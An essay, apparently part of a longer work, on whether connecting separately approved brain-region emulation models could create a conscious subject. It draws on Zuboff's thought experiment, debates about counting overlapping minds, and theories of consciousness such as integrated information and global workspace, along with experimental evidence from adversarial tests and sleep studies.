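In Zuboff's philosophical tale *The Story of a Brain* (1981), scientists keep a young man's brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. After a watchman splits the brain in two, they consider joining the halves by wire or radio, but the signals would arrive slightly late. So they fit each half with a device programmed to deliver the impulses that the other half would have sent. Since neither half now affects the other, they move the halves to separate laboratories and see no need to run both on the same day. At each step, a colleague named Cassander worries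 that they are discarding something essential: first the closeness of the halves, then their causal connection, then their timing. The others always answer that the change makes no difference to the neurons.

Their successors keep dividing the brain, and a thousand years later every neuron has its own bath and attendant. An attendant called Spoilar then reasons that if location, causes and timing don't matter, one neuron of each type firing once supplies all the activity that any experience needs, and neurons in ordinary heads do that already. Every possible experience would then occur almost automatically, and Spoilar's own experiences would be no evidence that he had a brain, or that there were any brains. The scientists' theory began with discoveries about brains, but it has undermined the reasons for believing that brains exist.

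So at least one of Cassander's conditions must matter, but Zuboff leaves open which. A natural choice is to drop closeness and keep causal connection. Chalmers's account of organization supports this, because it includes how the state of each part depends on the states of the others, and a programmed device breaks that dependence. If something unexpected happened in one half of the brain, the other half would carry on with its program. A critic can answer that nothing unexpected did happen, and that every neuron fired as it would have in an intact brain. It does seem strange that a man's pleasure should depend on what his neurons would have done in circumstances that never arose, but Spoilar's conclusion is much stranger.

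The fifth laboratory could do something like Zuboff's story by running its four models together, saving all the signals between them, and later replaying those signals into each model separately, in four cities over four weeks. Each model would go through the same states as in the joined run. If a joint subject requires causal connection between the models, the separate replays contain no such subject. They would then be a safer way to study the joined system's activity, though the laboratory would still have to run that system once to record the signals. If only the pattern of activity matters, four separately permitted runs could together produce an experience, and an inspector who checked for links between the models would find none.

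### What if the parts are subjects already?

The second premise depends on how much a single model covers. A model of the whole cortex, running alone, is more likely to be a subject than a model of the visual cortex. If even the visual model were a subject, its permit would be a mistake and this version of the argument would fail. But anyone can repeat the argument with smaller pieces. Few people believe that one simulated neuron is a subject. If the finished emulation is a subject and its neurons aren't, then joining non-subjects must create a subject at some scale. We don't know whether this happens within regions or only when regions are joined.

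A region model might also be a subject of experience only when it is connected to other models. The visual model, for example, might feel nothing by itself but start to have experiences once the thalamus model drives it. The subject would then be a part of the joined system rather than the whole, but the regulator's tests would still have missed it.

Panpsychists, who think experience is present in the basic constituents of matter, have a more radical objection to the second premise. In *Combining Minds*, Luke Roelofs defends Combinationalism, the thesis that a subject's experiences are sometimes nothing more than combinations of the experiences of smaller subjects that compose it (quoted in *Putting our minds together*, a critical response). Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, report that Roelofs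 takes every collection of concrete things to be a distinct conscious subject. On that view, the four laboratories' computers formed a subject before anyone connected them.

The standard objection is the combination problem. As Roelofs (2020) explains it, critics say that how many simple minds combine into a complex one is just as hard to understand as how mindless things produce a mind. In William James's famous illustration, twelve people each think of one word of a sentence, and nobody thinks the whole sentence.

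Part of Roelofs's answer is a principle called Experience Inheritance, roughly that a whole has whatever experiences its parts have. *Putting our minds together* disputes this principle. It sounds odd to say that a football crowd has a toothache whenever one spectator does. A defender could point out that wholes often do what their parts do, as when a person touches a wall because her hand touches it. This argument seems less convincing for pain, because we expect whoever has a pain to be able to notice it, and the crowd can't.

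The combination problem doesn't arise for anyone who accepts the second premise, because on that view the four region models contain no minds to combine. If Roelofs is right, a ban on artificial subjects could not work, because everything is a subject. But Roelofs also recognises "intelligent subjects", and not every collection of things forms one. A regulator could still ask whether joining the models creates an intelligent subject, or a subject that suffers.

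### What could joining produce, and how should we count it?

If the fifth laboratory connects its four models, there are at least five possible results. They differ in how many individuals would have interests that might matter.

| Result of joining | Subjects before | Subjects after | What it means for moral counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | 0 | 0 | The joined system has no welfare to count. |
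| One new subject | 0 | 1 | There is one new individual, which none of the four reviews considered. |
| Several subjects side by side | 0 | 2 or more | Each individual's suffering counts separately, although they share a machine. |
| Overlapping subjects | 0 | 2 or more, or no definite number | An experience that two subjects share might count once or twice. |
| Parts that were subjects already | 1 to 4 | Possibly fewer, the same or more | At least one permit was a mistake, and joining might merge subjects or add another. |

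More than one subject could form at once if, for example, the visual and thalamic models exchanged a lot of activity, the motor and prefrontal models did the same, and little passed between the two pairs.

Overlapping subjects are the hardest to count. Two subjects overlap if they have some of the very same experiences. Cochrane (2020) thinks this is most likely true of a pair of conjoined twins with connected brains. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a 2022 talk based on a joint project with Roelofs, Sebo asks whether a unit of pleasure shared by two minds should count once or twice. He leans towards once, but adds that each mind might also take pleasure in having it, which would add to the total. The same reasoning applies to pain. If a shared pain has a badness of 5 and each subject's distress about it has a badness of 2, the total is 9 if the pain counts once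 and 14 if it counts twice.

Two imaginary cases from Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that counting a shared experience once seems wrong when two subjects overlap only a little, and that counting it twice seems wrong when they overlap almost completely. In the first case, two aliens each have a million experiences of their own and share only one, the faint sound of a distant motor. If the shared experience were a pain instead, two almost entirely separate individuals would be in pain, and it would be odd to ignore one of them because they have a little tissue in common. In the second case, the aliens share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot and the other a red dot. Counting everything twice because of that difference would nearly double the moral weight of what is practically one individual.

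*Mostly Overlapping Minds* (2023) considers another possibility, that minds like these have separate but very similar experiences rather than literally sharing them. There would then be two pains, and it would be obvious to count both. It is hard to see how any measurement of the models' activity could distinguish one shared pain from two matching ones.

Joining might change how much welfare there is as well as how many subjects have it. Sebo suggests that connections between minds could make pleasures more intense, but could also use resources that would otherwise produce pleasure. He doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

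There is also a risk of counting too many subjects. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* discusses whether, if all the people of China together formed a mind, China minus one person would be another mind with its own moral weight. Similarly, if the full set of four models is a subject, it isn't obvious why a set of three doing nearly the same thing shouldn't be one too.

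### Can subjects contain other subjects?

Some philosophers avoid this multiplication with an anti-nesting principle, under which no conscious being can contain another. Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that nothing that can feel pain has parts that can separately feel pain. Integrated information theory has a principle with a similar effect. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) uses that theory to argue tentatively that groups such as companies and states have no consciousness of their own.

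Schwitzgebel (2015) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that materialists should accept consciousness in groups whose members are spread out in space, because they usually accept that rabbits are conscious and that aliens with very different bodies could be. The United States takes in information, monitors itself and pursues goals, and it is hard to name an ability relevant to consciousness that a rabbit has and the country lacks.

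Putnam's principle would rule out this conclusion, but a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block challenges it. In Block's case, tiny conscious organisms enter your brain and take over the jobs of some of your neurons, so that your brain works just as before. Putnam's principle implies that you could no longer feel pain if even one of those organisms could.

In *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, Kammerer (2015) proposes a narrower principle, under which a whole lacks a conscious state if two conditions hold. First, some part does a job that requires it to have conscious thoughts or feelings about the whole. Second, without a part doing that kind of job, the whole would lack the organization that normally produces the state. American citizens have conscious thoughts about the United States, and the country couldn't function as it does without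 those thoughts, so the principle rules out a national consciousness. Block's organisms only do what neurons can do without any thoughts, so you stay conscious.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies with a story about Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and manages its video feeds from a stretch of ocean trench. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns of it and keeps working. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its view of the trench. His job then arguably requires a conscious thought about the group, so the group's visual experience of the trench disappears. By Thursday he feels better and the experience returns, although the video processing has been the same all week.

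Kammerer could set a stricter standard for when a job requires a conscious thought. But Schwitzgebel points out that functionalists think any mental task can be broken into steps too simple to need consciousness, so a strict enough standard might never be met. This looks like a serious problem for Kammerer's principle, though Schwitzgebel also calls Kammerer's defence of an anti-nesting principle the best he has encountered.

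However that dispute is resolved, neither principle can justify the region-by-region rule. Each rules out a conscious whole only if the whole has conscious parts of some kind, and the permits depend on the judgement that these parts aren't conscious. Putnam's principle also has the odd consequence that if the regulator had mistakenly approved a model that could feel pain, the joined system containing it could not feel pain as a whole. Kammerer's principle would still allow the joined system to be conscious in that case, because the visual model doesn't need conscious thoughts about the joined system to send it spikes.

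### Must the number of subjects be a whole number?

Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that we can always count subjects, though everyone in the dispute over nesting talks as if we can. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, as the taste of cake and the warmth of tea do for someone having both. They borrow a case from Roelofs in which two conscious brains grow together, one neural connection at a time, until there is a single subject. Unless the number of subjects jumps from two to one at some connection, there must be stages at which it is neither. They find such a jump implausible and know of no good argument that one must always occur.

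*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023) describes an AI that consists of a computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. With enough of the right links between these parts, the AI would plausibly be one subject of experience. With very few, it would be 200 or 201. For a system in between, choosing a middle number such as 101 would wrongly imply something like a crowd of 101 people. The paper suggests that a map of how strongly the parts are linked might describe such a system better than any single number.

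Many people find a case between zero subjects and one inconceivable, because even the faintest experience we can imagine is still an experience. It seems equally impossible to imagine tasting the cake and feeling the tea neither quite together nor quite apart. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that such attempts must fail, because we are trying to imagine one definite experience of being something for which there is no one definite thing it is like to be. Their reply removes an objection but doesn't show that such subjects exist. The argument that they do exist rests on theories of consciousness, most of which tie it to processes that can be partial. For example, if a brain makes information available to 85 per cent of the systems that could use it, a theory based on sharing information widely may not clearly imply whether the information is conscious.

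The fifth laboratory could adjust the coupling strengths in its equation, which would change the connections in much smaller steps than connecting one whole region at a time. If the regulator judged correctly, there are no subjects when every coupling strength is zero. If the system is a subject at full strength, Schwitzgebel and Nelson's reasoning suggests that at some strengths in between, the number of subjects is neither clearly zero nor clearly one. At those strengths, a yes-or-no question on a permit form about whether the system is a subject would have no correct answer.

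## What would theories of consciousness require of the connections?

The argument from a complete emulation doesn't show which connections would create a subject of experience. Scientific theories of consciousness are more specific, because each proposes a feature that distinguishes conscious brain activity from other brain activity. Most of these features depend on how parts of the brain affect each other, so a regulator could apply the theories to the connections between models as well as to the models themselves. But a connection that is decisive under one theory can be irrelevant under another.

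### Integrated information in two units

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from the properties of experience and looks for physical systems whose causes and effects have the same properties. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, hold that every experience exists for whoever has it, is specific, unified and structured, and has definite borders. Unity and definite borders matter most when someone joins two systems, and they correspond to the requirements called integration and exclusion.

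A system is integrated to the extent that it determines its own states in ways that its parts, taken separately, do not. A simple example has two units, A and B, each of which can be 0 or 1. IIT calculations treat their four combined states as equally likely. One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, so the pair's present state can carry at most 2 bits about its next state.

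Suppose each unit copies the other at every step. If A is 0 and B is 1, then next A will be 1 and B will be 0. The present state of the whole completely determines its next state, so it carries 2 bits of information about that next state. Considered alone, A's present value doesn't help predict its next value, which will be copied from B. The same is true of B, so the separated parts carry 0 bits.

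If each unit copies itself instead, the whole still carries 2 bits, but each part now predicts its own future perfectly and carries 1 bit. The parts already carry everything. As a formula:

whole minus parts = I(A and B now; A and B next) − I(A now; A next) − I(B now; B next)

Here I(x; y) is the number of bits that x carries about y. The table adds two further cases.

| How the units behave | Bits the whole carries | Bits the separated parts carry | Difference |
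|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each copies itself | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each copies the other, with an error one time in ten | 1.06 | 0 | 1.06 |
| B copies A, and a coin toss sets A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third case resembles lowering a parameter in the coupling equation. The pair becomes less integrated as each unit follows the other less reliably, and integration falls to zero when the units make errors half the time.

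The whole-minus-parts subtraction is an illustration, not the full measure of IIT 4.0. The full measure applies to the particular state a system is in, not to an average over all its states, and it covers the system's past as well as its future. It also requires every part to affect the rest and be affected by it. In the last row of the table, A influences B but B does not influence A, so the full measure is zero even though the subtraction gives 1 bit. Under IIT, then, a one-way connection from a visual model to a motor model could not create a joint subject, however much information it carried.

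For larger systems, the result also depends on where one makes the cut. If a system consists of two unconnected pairs of units, and the members of each pair copy each other, splitting it into four single units loses 4 bits, but splitting it between the pairs loses nothing. IIT uses the cut that makes the least difference, so the four units together score zero and only the pairs are integrated. Roughly, a joined brain model's integration would be limited by the place where its parts are most weakly connected.

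Joining two systems can still produce integration that neither had. Suppose A passes its state to B, and C passes its state to D, with no other links. Each pair scores zero under the full measure. If a laboratory connects B to C and D to A, the four units form a ring in which each one eventually affects all the others, and the ring scores above zero.

### When would two subjects become one?

Any large network contains many overlapping systems that are integrated to some degree. Under the exclusion postulate, as Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Integrated information theory*, a patch of matter is conscious only if it has more integrated information than every other patch that overlaps with it.

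Suppose an engineer connects two systems that each score 10 (these values are invented). If the connection is weak, the joined system might score 4. It isn't a subject, because it overlaps with both originals and scores less than either. The originals are still two subjects, which now exchange signals. The same holds if the joined system scores 9.9. At 10.1, it outscores both originals and replaces them as the only subject. If the engineer later rewired the first system so that it scored 12 alone, while the joined system stayed at 10.1, the joined system would stop being a subject.

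So joining can abruptly reduce the number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this kind of jump implausible, but under IIT there is always a definite count. The postulate also makes it harder for brain regions to merge than one might expect. Regions have dense internal wiring and fewer links to each other, so a cluster of neurons inside the visual model could easily have more integrated information than the four-region assembly.

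The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that exclusion conflicts with another of IIT's axioms, that experience exists for itself. If a subject can vanish because someone strengthens a cable outside it, its existence seems to depend on its surroundings. Barrett and colleagues reply that the axiom makes experience independent of any outside observer's point of view, which is compatible with outside matter affecting it. The reply removes the contradiction, but it may still seem odd that a tiny change in a cable could end two subjects at once.

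### Why software would not count

None of this would apply to the fifth laboratory's system if it ran on ordinary computers. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to small networks of logic gates and to a basic stored-program computer that simulated them exactly. They concluded that two systems can do the same things without having the same experience, and that this holds whatever the simulated system does.

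*Only what exists can cause* (2022) compares a system of four logic gates with a 117-gate computer that simulates it. The four-gate system is a single integrated whole, while the computer, taken as a whole, has zero integrated information. Parts of the computer, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little of their own, but their causal structure is trivial and would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

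This is because IIT concerns how physical components affect each other. The original gates act on one another directly, while the computer stores their states as values in memory, which shared circuits read, process and rewrite. Raising a coupling strength from zero to its maximum changes some of those values but not the machine's wiring. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded more generally that digital computers would experience next to nothing even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain.

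Chalmers has asked why IIT rules out consciousness in ordinary computer architectures. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses his question using three small circuits, each with eight possible states. All three stay in their present state when the input is 0 and move to the next state when it is 1, so they behave identically. But each encodes its eight states differently in its components, and the circuits differ in their integrated causal structure. IIT's supporters think a simulated brain differs from a real one in the same way, on a vast scale.

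This conflicts less directly with Chalmers's neuron-replacement argument than it may seem. In his thought experiment, each chip takes over the connections of the neuron it replaces, so the silicon brain keeps the physical pattern of cause and effect. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of IIT, accepts that such a brain would be conscious. The disagreement is about whether a program that reproduces the pattern in memory also has the organization that matters for consciousness.

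A regulator who accepted IIT would therefore inspect the hardware. The same four models could be harmless on a conventional supercomputer but less clearly harmless on neuromorphic chips, whose physical circuits act on each other somewhat as neurons do. *Only what exists can cause* excludes fully neuromorphic machines and quantum computers from its conclusion. IIT implies that silent neurons with working connections can contribute to an experience, so on brain-like hardware even an unused connection could matter, and an inspector who monitored only the traffic between chips could miss it.

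### Objections to integrated information theory

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised one of the best-known objections to integrated information theory in 2014. A flat grid of simple logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours, can have any amount of integrated information if it is big enough, even when every gate is inactive. The theory therefore implies that a large enough idle grid would be more conscious than a person, which is hard to believe.

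Barrett and colleagues reply that a high score need not mean a rich conscious life. Under IIT, the grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, with no objects and no sense of time. They admit that it is still counterintuitive for the grid to experience anything. A regulator would also still have some reason for concern, because IIT's supporters use grid-like wiring among neurons to explain why visual experience feels spread out in space. A visual model on suitable hardware might therefore be a subject before anyone joined it to another model.

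IIT also implies that all matter belongs to some conscious system. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, call the smallest of these systems "ontological dust" and don't regard them as conscious in any meaningful way. Critics still see this as a form of panpsychism. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, replies that any complete theory must count some very simple system as minimally conscious, and that adding a size limit merely to avoid that result would be unscientific. This seems a fair defence of IIT against its rivals, but a regulator would still need to know which systems have welfare worth protecting. Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT can capture the capacity for suffering.

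A more practical objection is that nobody can calculate the score of a brain, or of a realistic model of one. The number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the number of units, so Albantakis and others work with toy networks of about three to six units. Barrett and colleagues argue that more computing power wouldn't solve the problem, because the formulas apply to systems whose next state depends only on their present state, whereas brain activity, as scientists usually describe it, also depends on earlier states. The score is undefined for such systems, so real region models currently have no values corresponding to the 10 and the 10.1 in the example above.

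Researchers use substitutes instead. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, as IIT predicts. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the result fits other theories about as well. It also fits "weak" IIT, which links integration to consciousness in brains and makes no claim about all physical systems. Someone who accepts only the weak version has no grounds for exempting software.

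In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument, which concerns whether experiments could ever support IIT. In principle, engineers could replace a network with feedback with a one-way network that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Under IIT the first could be conscious and the second could not, yet both would give the same reports in every experiment. Albantakis replies that the argument ignores first-person experience. Healthy adults can confirm from their own experience that their reports are true, but the one-way network would have no experience to check its reports against. That may let people test the theory on themselves, but nobody can check what the theory implies about a simulated mouse cortex this way.

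### Feedback within the visual areas

Other leading theories concern what a system does with information, and their supporters usually allow that software could do the same. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) uses several of these theories to assess artificial systems. Under these theories, the fifth laboratory's coupling software matters a great deal.

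Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist, developed recurrent processing theory, which ties conscious perception to feedback among sensory areas. When an image appears, signals first sweep forward from V1 to areas that respond to more complex features. That may be enough to categorize the image and even trigger a response. But according to the theory, a person consciously sees the image only when the later areas send signals back and activity starts to circulate. The theory doesn't require the prefrontal cortex to take part.

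The crucial connections could therefore lie inside a single permitted model. A biophysical simulation of V1 and some higher visual areas, with links in both directions, might already qualify. If it did, connecting it to other regions would not change whether a subject exists.

The digital twin by Wang and colleagues is a harder case because its predicted neurons have no effect on each other, so any feedback would have to occur in the network that computes visual features. Albantakis notes that recurrent processing theory allows for consciousness in software only if a loop in the algorithm is enough. If the theory requires physical feedback, it rules out consciousness in ordinary computers, much as IIT does.

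Loops are also extremely common in brains and programs. Critics have argued that a handful of neurons could satisfy theories of this kind, and Albantakis lists Lamme among those willing to accept that such simple systems would be minimally conscious. A regulator who agreed would have to decide which loops are big or complex enough to matter.

### Broadcasting across regions

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. In this theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and compete for access to a shared workspace. When one succeeds, the workspace broadcasts its information to the rest, and this broadcast makes the information conscious. For example, a visual process could make the sight of a shadow available to processes for memory, planning and movement at once.

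In the neural version of the theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, the workspace is a long-range network in which the prefrontal cortex is especially important. Information enters it through ignition, when weak, local activity suddenly grows and spreads between distant regions. Feedback coupling could produce something similar. In the earlier two-unit example, strong enough feedback made activity grow without limit. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so in a brain model the growth would level off at a high plateau.

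To meet these requirements, the connections would have to run in both directions, be strong enough for ignition and reach several specialised regions. A one-way connection from the visual model to the prefrontal model would fail. Feedback between the two would come closer, but a workspace with only two regions would have few regions to broadcast to. Adding the motor model would provide one more. The thalamus might also help, because *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* describes routes through it from one cortical area to another, with strong synapses that may help to start ignition.

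Nobody has specified how large a workspace must be. Doerig and colleagues described a network with two outer neurons and a small recurrent core that seems to meet the theory's functional criteria. Supporters generally resist calling such a network conscious, but Albantakis complains that they haven't stated what it lacks. She adds that the theory has no counterpart to exclusion. If three of the four models form a workspace inside a larger one, the theory doesn't determine whether there is one subject or two.

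A cautious reading avoids these problems by applying the theory only to healthy adult humans, but then it doesn't apply to brain models. On a more ambitious reading, any system with the right architecture is conscious. Aru, Larkum and Shine favour a different theory, but in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (2023) they think that supporters of the workspace theory should consider an artificial system with an equivalent workspace conscious.

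### Monitoring by the prefrontal cortex

Under higher-order theories, a perception is conscious only if another process represents or monitors it. In Hakwan Lau's version, called perceptual reality monitoring, mechanisms in the human prefrontal cortex assess whether sensory activity reflects the outside world or is noise or imagination. A visual model alone would not meet this requirement, because nothing in it makes that assessment.

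Connecting a prefrontal model might not be enough either. A model built to hold items in memory won't assess how reliable visual signals are just because it receives them. It would have to learn to, perhaps through joint training. A regulator therefore has a reason to treat joint training more cautiously than a fixed connection between two finished models.

It is less obvious that monitoring needs a return path. A prefrontal model could assess visual activity received over a one-way connection, even if the visual model had finished running days earlier. It would be strange if a recording became a conscious perception when another program checked it. A higher-order theorist could avoid this result by requiring the two processes to interact, but would then need to explain why interaction matters if monitoring is what makes perceptions conscious.

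Birch notes that the most demanding theories tie sentience to complex computations that may require distinctively primate mechanisms in the prefrontal cortex. If one of those theories is right, no combination of modeled mouse regions would be enough for sentience. Lau's theory is less restrictive, since he allows that other animals may monitor their perceptions by different means.

### A gate in the thalamus

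Dendritic integration theory concerns certain large neurons in layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex. Their branches near the cell body receive information about the outside world, and their branches near the surface of the cortex receive signals from higher cortical areas and from parts of the thalamus that project widely. If both sets of branches are active at about the same time, the cell is much more likely to fire a rapid burst of spikes.

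According to the theory, consciousness depends on these two compartments interacting. The higher-order thalamus seems to help control whether they interact, through a type of receptor that artificial networks usually leave out. Aru, Larkum and Shine report that various anaesthetics uncouple the compartments. The cell can still fire, but signals arriving at its upper branches no longer influence its output.

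*Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (Aru, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) describes supporting evidence from animals. In one experiment, researchers blew puffs of air at an animal's hind limb and measured calcium activity in the upper branches. The response was four times as strong in quiet wakefulness as under anaesthesia, and fourteen times as strong when the animal moved its limb in reaction to the puff. In another, mice learned to lick in response to faint touches on their whiskers. Activity in the upper branches predicted which touches they would detect, and when researchers stimulated those branches, the mice sometimes licked without having been touched. These results connect the cells closely to detection, but not necessarily to experience, because a mouse could lick in response to something it didn't consciously feel.

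Aru and colleagues predicted in 2019 that cortical processing is unconscious unless layer 5 cells integrate it with the parts of the thalamus that project widely across the cortex. If so, a model of the visual cortex alone would have no experience, however detailed it was. Connecting it to the prefrontal model wouldn't change that, but connecting it to the thalamus model could.

The thalamus model would need the widely projecting cells, and the visual model would need layer 5 cells with two interacting compartments. The Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex meets neither condition, since it has no thalamus and its neurons' branches conduct signals only passively. But smaller models already include suitable cells. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* presents a biophysical model of cortex whose results are consistent with dendritic integration theory. The paper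 also describes the theory as a possible cellular mechanism for workspace and recurrent processing theories, so a regulator need not treat all three as rivals.

Aru, Larkum and Shine doubt that present-day software is conscious. They suspect that consciousness may depend on processes inside living cells that current programs don't simulate, but they don't claim that only living things can be conscious. Their doubts are about missing detail, and modellers are trying to add more.

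Bjorn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms have defended theories that place the basis of sentience in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Birch counts these among the reasonable theories. On these theories, the four regions together would not be enough for sentience, however the laboratory connected them.

### Where the verdict changes

The table below applies five theories to four assemblies. It assumes detailed biophysical models, feedback coupling and an ordinary digital computer. "Possibly" means that an assembly has the regions and connections the theory seems to require but might lack something else. Verdicts in bold differ from those for the visual model alone.

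| Assembly | Integrated information | Recurrent processing | Global workspace | Higher-order | Dendritic integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual alone | No | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Visual and thalamus | No | Possibly | No | No | **Possibly** |
| Visual and prefrontal | No | Possibly | **Doubtful** | **Possibly** | No |
| All four | No | Possibly | **Possibly** | **Possibly** | **Possibly** |

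Under three of the five theories, joining the models changes the conclusion about whether the system could have experiences, but the connection that matters depends on the theory. It is the one between the visual and thalamus models for dendritic integration theory, and between the visual and prefrontal models for the workspace and higher-order theories. A regulator who tested the first pair and found nothing worrying would therefore have learned little about the second. The motor model makes the least difference because it mainly gives the workspace another region to reach.

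The two columns without bold type are reassuring in different ways. Under IIT, models running on ordinary computers would not have experiences however they were connected, although the answer could change on brain-like hardware. Under recurrent processing theory, connecting the models doesn't change the answer only because it was already unclear whether the visual model had experiences on its own.

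### A test of two of the theories

Experiments might help a regulator decide which columns to take most seriously. In the largest direct test so far, the Cogitate project, supporters of IIT and global workspace theory worked with neutral researchers to agree on predictions and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

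The project recruited 256 people. Researchers recorded brain activity in 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging and in 102 with magnetic sensors outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for occasional targets. All the images were easy to see. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

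The first prediction was about where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A computer using data from the implanted electrodes could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy from activity at the back of the brain, and with about 70 per cent accuracy from the prefrontal cortex. Both theories allowed for that. But workspace theory also implied that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about which way a face was pointing. The electrodes and scans showed no such information there. The magnetic recordings gave 35 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and even that small difference might have come from signals leaking from other areas. Electrode recordings from the back of the brain gave about 95 per cent accuracy for the direction of the face.

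The second prediction was about timing. Under IIT, activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the image does. Activity at 25 of the 657 electrodes there did, which was enough to pass the agreed test, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 showed both bursts. An exploratory search found one that did, though earlier than predicted.

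The third prediction, about connections between areas, is the most relevant to joining brain models. IIT's supporters expected higher and lower visual areas to stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. The researchers found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than expected. In their planned analysis of the electrode data, they also failed to find the link that workspace theory predicted between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, though they did find one using an exploratory method. The connectivity evidence against IIT is weaker than readers might assume from the number of participants, because only 12 of the electrodes in that analysis were in the lowest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

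*Beyond Cortical Signatures* says that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, and notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They tested where and when each theory's supporters expect activity in the human brain, but could not directly test the mathematics of IIT or the general idea of a workspace. Supporters of workspace theory could place the workspace elsewhere in the brain and keep the theory. The experiment also didn't compare images that people saw consciously with images they missed. Its results count against higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, but count less against theories in which it only makes content from other areas conscious.

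The missing prefrontal detail gives the fifth laboratory slightly less reason to treat the link between the visual and prefrontal models as decisive, but it doesn't show that the link is safe. Every participant had a human brain with all four regions already connected, so the experiment couldn't show what a visual cortex would experience without the others. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing the same two theories in mice and non-human primates, which would at least bring the evidence closer to the animals whose brains the four laboratories are modelling.

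## What do joined and divided brains show?

Some of the best evidence about whether connections matter to consciousness comes from brains whose connections have changed. Sleep and anaesthesia weaken communication between regions for a few hours, and epilepsy surgery can end it permanently. In a few cases, abnormal development or an experiment has linked two brains.

### Sending a pulse through a sleeping brain

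In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005) tested how far a signal travels across the cortex as people fall asleep. They held a magnetic coil over the heads of six volunteers and sent brief pulses into the right premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Sixty electrodes on the scalp recorded the response. The pulses were too weak to make a muscle twitch, and the volunteers said they didn't notice them.

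When the volunteers were awake, the pulse produced a response within about 15 milliseconds. Activity then moved among connected areas, some of them several centimetres away, for about 300 milliseconds. People who wake from non-REM sleep early in the night often report little or no experience. During non-REM sleep, the initial response was about twice as large, but the activity stayed where it started and had ended by 150 milliseconds.

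The fibres between those areas remain in place during sleep. One explanation is that in non-REM sleep, cortical neurons tend to fall silent briefly after being active, which stops a strong local response from spreading. In the coupling equation, this would change Fᵢ, the rule by which each region responds to input, but not the weights or the dial gᵢⱼ. Listing every connection between two models, with its strength, might therefore not reveal whether the system behaves like a waking brain or a sleeping one.

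Checking whether the models' activity rises and falls together wouldn't help much either, because distant areas of the cortex can stay synchronised during non-REM sleep. The inspector would have to disturb one model and see what happens in the others.

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) expresses the result of that kind of test as a number. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a pulse, estimate where the responses occurred, and make a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. They enter 1 wherever the pulse had a statistically significant effect and 0 everywhere else, then measure how far an algorithm can compress the table.

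If the response stays in one spot, the table is nearly all zeros and compresses to almost nothing. If every area does the same thing at the same time, the table is repetitive and also compresses well. The score is high only if many areas respond, and in different ways from one another.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues established the index's usual cut-off, 0.31, in 2016, using recordings from 150 people who could report, at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. The cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions in those recordings without error. Among patients with severe brain injuries, 36 of the 38 in a minimally conscious state scored above it, as did nine of the 43 whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. Those nine may have had experiences they couldn't show, or the index may have been wrong about them.

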